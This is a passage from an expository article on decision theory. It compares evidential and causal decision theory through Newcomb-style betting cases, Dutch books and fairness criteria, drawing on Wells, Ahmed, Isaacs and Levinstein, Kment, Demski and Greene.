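An evidentialist could instead say that one-boxers are rich because they reason well. Wells answers with a case in which an observer fills the opaque box only for people with blue eyes. Every month, Blue, who has blue eyes, takes just the opaque box, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes. Blue gets rich, but only because of his eyes, and he leaves $1,000 behind each time. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan, one-boxers are rich for a similar reason, since they tend to have a kind of brain that the predictor rewards.

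*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* calls this reply the "opportunity defence" because it holds that two-boxers never had the chance to make more than $1,000. The paper argues that philosophers can't use this defence if they accept a certain view of Frankfurt cases, in which someone acts on his own but a hidden device would have stopped him from doing anything else. *Richness and rationality* defends Lewis's view that the argument from riches doesn't settle the dispute. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer conclude that the sign of a rational person is how much wealth she creates in the long run, however much she ends up with. Taking both boxes always creates an extra $1,000, and settling on the $100 nearly always creates an extra $99.

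Evidentialists can consistently count wealth in Newcomb's problem and ignore it in the cosmic ray problem if they always compare people who share the agent's evidence. That comparison favors taking one box in the first problem and the $1 in the second. But Wells identifies this comparison with news value, so it can't independently support evidential decision theory. To use wealth as independent evidence, evidentialists have to let their critics compare people in other ways too, and evidential agents are poorer in some of those comparisons.

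### Betting on the Red Sox

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed a case of this kind in 2008. Two baseball teams, the Yankees and the Red Sox, play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. The agent must bet on one team before each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win.

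| | Told that she will win | Told that she will lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bets on the Red Sox | $2 | −$1 |

An evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet has the higher news value whatever she hears. Since the Red Sox win only one game in ten, she loses an average of 0.9 · $1 − 0.1 · $2 = $0.70 per game. Someone who always bet on the Yankees would gain $0.70 per game.

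Ahmed and Price call the example "subtly incoherent". As Wells explains the objection, the example mixes two points of view. The agent expects bets on the Red Sox to do worse before the predictor speaks, but evidential decision theory recommends those bets only after the predictor speaks, when she expects them to do better. For example, among people who hear that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox get $2 and the others get $1.

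Ahmed compares her to a man who has been fainting all weekend and is wondering whether to see a doctor. People who go for a check-up on a Monday are ill in 90% of those weeks, while people who stay at home are ill in only 10%. These figures give him no reason to stay at home, because he already knows he is probably ill. The comparison is imperfect because his fainting doesn't depend on whether he sees a doctor, whereas what the predictor tells the agent depends on how she will bet. If she always bets on the Yankees, she hears good news nine times in ten, compared with once in ten if she always bets on the Red Sox.

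A causal agent may not do any better. Arntzenius claims that she always bets on the Yankees, but this holds only if she has no beliefs about which bet she will make. Wells considers an agent who has such beliefs and hears that she will lose. Causal decision theory favors betting on the Yankees only if she thinks they have more than a two-thirds chance of winning. Since she is going to lose, they will win only if she bets against them. She therefore bets on the Yankees only if she is less than one-third confident that she will. Once she is confident that she will make either bet, causal decision theory favors the other.

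If she instead hears that she will win, her belief about which team she will bet on confirms itself. If she is sure that she will bet on the Red Sox, she is sure that they will win, so she bets on them. The same is true of the Yankees. So a causal agent can also fulfil a prophecy about her own act, if a predictor has linked that act to the result of the game.

### A coin toss with equal opportunities

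Wells wanted a case in which the causal advice is stable and everyone gets the same chances. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, absurdly, pay $3,000 for it. Once someone has filled the box, a predictor forecasts which she will do and sets a light:

- If the box holds the check and the forecast is that she will take it for free, the light is on.
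- If the box holds the invoice and the forecast is that she will pay for it, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

The agent may look at the light before she decides, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

Suppose she looks, the light is on, and the predictor is perfect. If she pays for the box, it must contain the check, because an invoice together with that forecast would have turned the light off. Paying is therefore worth $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-third chance of the invoice, so that is worth about $2,667. Similar reasoning applies if the light is off, and an evidential agent pays for the box in both cases. These are the average results, with the share of occasions on which each kind of person sees each light:

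| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the box | $3,000 (1 in 4) | −$3,667 (3 in 4) | −$2,000 |
| Takes it for free | $2,667 (3 in 4) | −$4,000 (1 in 4) | $1,000 |

An evidential agent who hasn't yet looked can foresee all this. She pays the $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, then takes the box for free, and loses an average of $1,000. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains an average of $1,000. Wells derives the same choices for a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

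A fair coin settles what is in the box before the predictor arrives, so evidential agents can't blame their losses on being given worse boxes. Wells concludes that they are poorer because following their theory leads them to choose badly. He adds that their inability to bind themselves doesn't explain the losses, since causal agents make money even though they can't bind themselves either.

According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed replied in 2020 that the two agents aren't facing the same decision, because they have different beliefs about what they will do. We can test this reply by giving them the same beliefs. If both expect to pay for the box after seeing the light, both pay the $2,000 to avoid the light, and both lose $1,000 on average. If both expect to take the box for free, both look. The causal agent then gains her $1,000, but the evidential agent changes her mind, pays for the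 box and loses $2,000. So the difference in beliefs explains why only one of them pays to avoid the light, but not why the evidential agent would pay for the box.

Ahmed can give the same answer here as he gave about the Red Sox. Among people who see the same light, those who pay for the box end up richer, as each column of the table shows. They are poorer overall only because they see the light off three times as often, which is bad news. But the light is worth nothing in itself, and people who pay for the box find the check in it just as often as everyone else. An evidentialist who compares people only within a column must say that those who pay choose well, even though they spend $3,000 on something they could have had for free.

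### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein also reject evidential decision theory, but they aren't satisfied with these cases. They find it odd that anyone would predict whether a bet will win, and they accept Ahmed's reply to Wells. In their own case, John pays $1 to rig a light while he waits to learn whether his captors will torture him. They think this case turns the argument from riches against evidentialists.

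In Newcomb's problem, evidential agents at least end up with more money. In John's case, if all 2,000 prisoners in the earlier count pay whenever they see a red light, they spend $2,180 in total and prevent no torture. Isaacs and Levinstein reuse each step of Ahmed and Price's argument: not paying has the better average return, everyone can see this, so evidential decision theory tells people to do something that will foreseeably go worse.

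An evidentialist can again reply that, among prisoners who see a dim red light, a smaller share of those who pay face torture than of those who don't. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that any sensible theory does best by its own measure. They therefore think that the strongest objection to a theory is a case that makes its measure look foolish, and that John's payment is such a case.

Lewis said that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational", which Ahmed pointed out could mean several things. Ahmed would reserve the charge for theories that tell people to manipulate their own beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes them think everything is fantastic. Evidential decision theory doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but John does something close to taking the pill when he spoils the signal about his future. The cosmic ray agent gives up $99 to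 avoid an act that would be bad news, so Lewis's charge of managing the news fits her, but she doesn't tamper with her evidence.

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes a set of bets that guarantees an evidential agent a loss. Experimenters wake a woman on Monday and again on Tuesday, erasing her memory in between. One coin makes Monday's room white or black, and a second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the two rooms are opposite colours. If she buys every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land. When she wakes in a white room, she gives opposite colours a probability of 2/3, so a causal agent values the later bet at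 22 and refuses it. An evidential agent treats buying it as evidence that she also buys it in the black room, if there is one. She therefore expects to gain 2/3 · 18 − 1/3 · 24 = 4 and accepts.

### When causal agents lose

Causal agents do worse in other cases, such as Death in Damascus, where Death waits in whichever city he expects the agent to choose. In Ahmed's version, the agent can pay $1 to let a coin pick Damascus or Aleppo, and Death can't predict how it will land.

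Suppose that survival is worth $1,000 to her and that she thinks Death is waiting in Damascus with probability *p*. On the causal calculation, her chance of surviving is *p* if she goes to Aleppo and 1 − *p* if she stays in Damascus. One of these is always at least 1/2. The coin gives her exactly 1/2 and costs $1, so she refuses it, chooses a city herself and almost certainly dies. An evidential agent pays for the coin because its news value is about $499, while the news value of choosing a city herself is almost nothing.

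Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, suggests a possible way out for the causal theorist. It builds on Joyce's view that deliberation in this case ends in a tie between the cities. The agent needs some procedure to break the tie, so her real choice is between a procedure that Death can predict and, for $1, one that he can't. Causal decision theory recommends paying the $1.

Another of Ahmed's cases has no predictor. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes an agent who is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She must either raise her arm or keep it down, and each choice is a bet on whether yesterday's state of the universe guaranteed that she would keep it down:

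| | It guaranteed "down" | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keeps it down | $1 | −$10 |

She can't influence yesterday's events, and raising her arm pays $9 more in each column, so a causal agent raises it. But if she raises it, yesterday's events can't have guaranteed that she would keep it down, so she loses $1 for certain. An evidential agent keeps her arm down and wins $1.

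Kment agrees with Ahmed about this bet but still takes both boxes in some versions of Newcomb's problem. He proposes that an agent should evaluate her options evidentially assuming that facts outside her influence determine her act, and causally assuming that they don't. She then averages the two results, weighted by how likely she thinks each assumption is. This proposal would apparently bring back the cosmic ray problem for anyone who believes in determinism. If she is sure that the past has already fixed which bill she takes, she evaluates the bills evidentially, and at *q* = 0 she takes the $1.

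### Demski's bets

Demski tried to build his Dutch book against causal agents from the cosmic ray problem, in reply to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. The agent can go left or right and normally goes left. A cosmic ray makes it go right once in a million times, and exploration does so once in a billion, so if it goes right, a ray has almost certainly struck.

Both bets in Demski's first pair apply only if the agent goes right. Before choosing, the agent can agree to give up 0.01 units of utility in return for 0.02 if a ray makes it go right. Given that it goes right, this bet is worth about 0.01, so either kind of agent accepts. During the choice, it can agree to gain 0.001 in return for losing 0.02 if there is a ray. A causal agent accepts because it calculates that going right leaves the chance of a ray at one in a million. An agent that makes both bets and goes right ends up 0.009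 worse off whether or not a ray strikes.

An evidential agent escapes. Given that it goes right, it expects to lose nearly 0.02 on the second bet, so it refuses. But Demski himself thinks little of this trick, because the causal agent loses only if it goes right, and it hardly ever does. He therefore offers a second pair that loses whatever the agent does:

| Bet | Certain payment | If the agent goes right and a ray has struck |
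|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | −1 millionth | +2 |
| During the choice | +0.1 millionth | −2 |
| Both | −0.9 millionths | 0 |

The first of these bets is good. The agent has about a one-in-a-million chance of going right because of a ray, so the bet, which costs 1 millionth, is worth 2 millionths.

Whether the agent accepts the second bet depends on how it calculates the chance of the same event while choosing. Suppose it multiplies its probability of going right by the probability of a ray if it goes right. A causal agent multiplies one in a million by one in a million and gets one in a trillion. The bet then looks nearly free, so the agent accepts and is certain to lose 0.9 millionths. An evidential agent treats a ray as almost certain given that the agent goes right, so it still puts the chance of the event at one in a million. It would expect to lose 2 millionths in return for a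 tenth of a millionth, so it refuses and keeps the good first bet.

But an evidential agent doesn't avoid the loss if it chooses the bet and the direction together. Given that it goes left, no ray has made it go right, so "go left and accept" looks a tenth of a millionth better than "go left and refuse". It accepts, as does a causal agent that sets its act to "left", and both are certain to lose. The safe method is to evaluate the decision to go left, which leaves a one-in-a-million chance that a ray will override it. An agent of either kind that reasons this way refuses the second bet.

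The trick also works only if the causal agent normally goes left. If "right" meant taking the $100 and "left" meant taking the $1, a causal agent that knew its own rule would expect to choose the $100. A ray would then make it take the $1, so it would almost never take the $100 because of a ray, and it would refuse the first bet. Demski adds that the argument requires every act to have a probability above zero. He also notes that new bets might change which way the agent goes, so he keeps them tiny, and he doesn't mind that the losses are tiny too.

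### Fair problems

If each theory loses money in some problem, we need to know which losses are evidence against a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that anyone can design a problem to favor a bad theory. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the act that comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards exactly the people who follow it. They call a problem unfair if it directly rewards or punishes people for their decision procedure. Rewarding people for a prediction of what they will do is fair in their view, because an agent only has to predictably take one box to get the million in Newcomb's problem.

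Greene makes a similar distinction. He says a fair test of a decision theory must not define its rewards in terms of the theory being tested, and he adds that the agents' probabilities must match the real chances. He says nobody would reject a flu treatment because it failed to cure patients who wrongly believed they had the flu.

The cosmic ray problem passes the first part of this test. Rays strike all agents equally often, and anyone who decides to take the $100 has the same prospects, whatever she believes and however she reached her decision. The agent's starting belief affects her winnings only by affecting what she chooses. By contrast, an experimenter who paid $100 to everyone who began the day expecting to take the $100, whichever bill they took, would be rewarding the belief itself.

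Greene's condition about beliefs is harder to apply, because an evidential agent could believe either that she will settle on the $1 or that she will settle on the $100, and either belief is accurate if she holds it firmly enough. Someone running the experiment would have to decide which belief to give her. If starting beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a one-in-a-million ray would leave evidential agents about a tenth of a cent poorer than causal agents on average. If lapses of attention reversed one choice in a hundred, the gap would be about $8, and at one in ten, about $29. If every evidential agent started at *q* = 0 and the ray was again one in a million, the gap would be $99.

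We could also ask for two things at once: that the agents we compare have the same beliefs, as Ahmed demanded of Wells, and that those beliefs are accurate, as Greene demands. There are three comparisons to consider:

| Evidential agent's q | Causal agent's q | Same belief? | Both accurate? | Causal agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | no | about $99 |
| 0 | 1 | no | yes | about $99 |
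| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | none |

A causal agent who starts at *q* = 0 is wrong about herself, since she will settle on the $100 anyway. So only the last comparison meets both conditions. In it, both agents settle on the $100 and neither is richer than the other.

A critic can fairly say that these conditions hide the theory's fault, because the second row exists only if an agent can correctly expect to leave $99 behind, which evidential decision theory allows and causal decision theory does not. But this objection is to how the theory combines an agent's beliefs with her choices. The $99 is an example of what that can cost her, and someone who thinks she chose correctly given her evidence can admit the cost and keep the theory.
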